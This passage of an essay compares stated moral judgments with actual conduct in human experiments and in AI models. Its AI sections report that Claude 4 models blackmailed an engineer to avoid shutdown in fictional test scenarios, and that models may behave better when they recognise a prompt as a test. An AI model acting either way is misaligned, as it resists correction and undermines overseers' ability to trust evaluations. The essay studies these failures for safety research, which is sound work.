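People don't seem to expect this. In a separate survey of 88 people, 74 percent predicted that participants would keep less money when the shocks were real.

The researchers then added detail to the imaginary version in stages. They lengthened the description, then had people work through all 20 decisions on a computer, then let them meet the volunteer and feel a sample shock. People said they would keep more money at each stage. In the last version, they said they would keep about as much as people with real money had kept, although the money and the shocks were still imaginary. That last group had only 15 people, but the result suggests that the short description was a bigger problem than the lack of real stakes. This is a concern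 for interview-style scenarios, since most of them are short descriptions.

In 2018, Dries Bostyn and colleagues tested a trolley-style dilemma with mice. Some participants believed that a machine was about to shock five mice and that they could redirect the shock to a single mouse in another cage. Others only imagined this situation, and they were about twice as likely to decline to redirect the shock. Participants' answers to standard dilemmas did not predict what they did.

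That failure may partly reflect how researchers score the dilemmas. They usually label action as utilitarian (aiming at the best overall result) and inaction as deontological (following a duty). *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises this practice. Someone who doesn't act may be obeying a principle or may have frozen, and a score that mixes the two would be a poor predictor.

The wording of the question can also affect the answer. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 people considered 24 dilemmas. Some said whether an act was acceptable, and others said whether they would do it. A close relationship with the victim affected what people said they would do more than what they judged acceptable. An interviewer who wants to predict conduct should therefore at least ask "What would you do?" as well as "What should Heinz do?", though the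 first question is still hypothetical.

### Models that advise and models that act

Much of the research on models' conduct compares their answers to one kind of question with their answers to another. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), for example, compares the general principles that models state with the choices they make in detailed scenarios. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with ten models and 47 people. Both groups filled in a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security and benevolence. They then read situations from Reddit and chose between actions that each expressed a different value.

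The questionnaire scores correlated with the choices at 0.41 for people and 0.32 for models. With only ten values, that difference means little. The experiment did not measure conduct, because people and models only picked options. Some of the mismatch between scores and choices is probably noise, since people who saw the same scenario twice, with the options in a different order, made the same choice only 69.4 percent of the time.

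An agent, a model that can use tools such as email or a web browser, comes closer to acting. *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents* (2026) gave web agents explicit values and preferences to follow. These instructions influenced the agents' choices, but so did whatever the web page made most noticeable, so a gap persisted between the stated values and the agents' actions.

The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. Its researchers placed AI models in fictional companies where the models could protect themselves or their goals by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Claude 4 models sometimes did so. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to the safety training at the time, which consisted almost entirely of conversations and didn't carry over well to situations where the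 model could act using tools. A model could therefore give decent answers in a chat and still behave badly as an agent.

Researchers tried several ways to reduce misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in 22 percent of runs across three tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, in which the assistant always declined to misbehave, lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

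But this kind of training didn't reduce misbehaviour on separate audits that covered other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, was trained on cases like the tests and almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such cases. A good score on a test is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in other situations if its developer trained it on that test.

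Another remedy trained the model on examples close to interview-style scenarios, in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice without having to act. This worked as well as the best test-like training while using about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broad audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why), the model still misbehaved 19 percent of the time.

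Lazar distinguishes between knowing what is right and being disposed to do it. The experiment shows that training a model to give well-reasoned advice can improve how it acts, but not that a model which already gives good advice will act well. The Claude 4 models are a reason to doubt that it will.

### Social desirability and test recognition

People in an interview often give answers that make them look good, which psychologists call social desirability. This makes their stated standards higher without changing what they do. It also raises some people's scores more than others', which weakens the link between scores and conduct. FeldmanHall and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by advertising their experiment as one about economic decisions. They also excluded four people who seriously doubted the experiment was real.

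A related problem with models is that they may respond differently when a prompt looks like a test. The signs can be fairly obvious, such as a tidy dilemma, an unknown company, or an inbox containing evidence of an engineer's affair. In January 2026, Anthropic released a new version of Petri, its tool for automatically auditing models' behaviour. It added 70 scenarios and improved the measures for making scenarios realistic, so that models are less likely to recognise them as tests.

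Recognising a test would usually make a model look better than it is. Suppose a model recognises three tests in four and misbehaves in only 2 percent of those, but misbehaves in 10 percent of real cases and of tests it doesn't recognise. The measured rate will be 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 percent, less than half the real rate.

The bias can also go the other way, so a bad result in an obviously artificial test may overstate how badly a model would behave at work. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude took the blackmail prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs often do in science fiction. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a different name.

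Social desirability mostly affects what people say, so researchers can compare people's answers with how they act when they don't know their morals are being studied. A model may recognise a test of its conduct as easily as an interview. If it behaves well in both because it recognises them as tests, its words and actions will seem to match, but they may not match when people use it for real work.

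### What a correlation of 0.3 would show

Predictive validity is the degree to which a test score predicts a later outcome, such as how well people behave. Researchers usually express it as a correlation between the two. For example, they might interview several hundred people about moral dilemmas, observe their conduct over the following year and find a correlation of 0.3 between interview scores and conduct.

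The scores would then account for 9 percent of the variation in conduct (0.3²). The table shows the share of each group whose conduct would be better than the median person's, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve.

| Correlation | Top half of interview scores | Top tenth of interview scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% | 71% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 90% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.3 between scores and conduct, an organisation that picks many volunteers from the top tenth of scorers can expect them to behave somewhat better on average than volunteers picked at random. But a high score doesn't justify trusting a particular volunteer, since 29 percent of the top scorers behave worse than the median person.

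The true correlation between interview scores and conduct could be higher than 0.3, because conduct is hard to measure and a single act may be weak evidence of how someone usually behaves. If the interview has a reliability of 0.8 and the measure of conduct has a reliability of 0.4, where 1 means no random error, the correlation without that error would be 0.3 / √(0.8 × 0.4), or about 0.53. This is a reason to observe people's conduct many times, but it doesn't make the original interview scores any better at predicting conduct.

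If everyone in the shock experiment had kept exactly £10 more than they said they would, the correlation between the stated and actual amounts would still be perfect, so even a perfect correlation wouldn't mean that people keep their word.

A correlation found in people also can't be assumed to hold in models. Researchers would have to measure it again, and they have few models to test. A correlation of 0.3 across ten independent models would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8. And current models aren't independent. In the scenarios Huang and colleagues used, the value profiles of any two models correlated at 0.99 or more, so there were hardly any differences for a score to predict.

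Kutasov and colleagues partly avoided this problem by training many experimental versions of a model on different material. Versions that gave better answers to open-ended questions about values also tended to do better on the blackmail test. But the researchers had designed the training to improve both, so the relationship may be weaker among models with unrelated training.

For a single model, researchers could instead compare answers and actions case by case. They would describe 100 situations and ask the model what an assistant should do, then recreate each situation as a task with working tools. In one task, the model would handle Ruth's paperwork for the care company and see a note that Mr Adeyemi is rationing his oats. If the model advises reporting such signs in 95 of the 100 descriptions but reports them in only 60 of the tasks, its advice does not reliably predict what it would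 do in Ruth's job.
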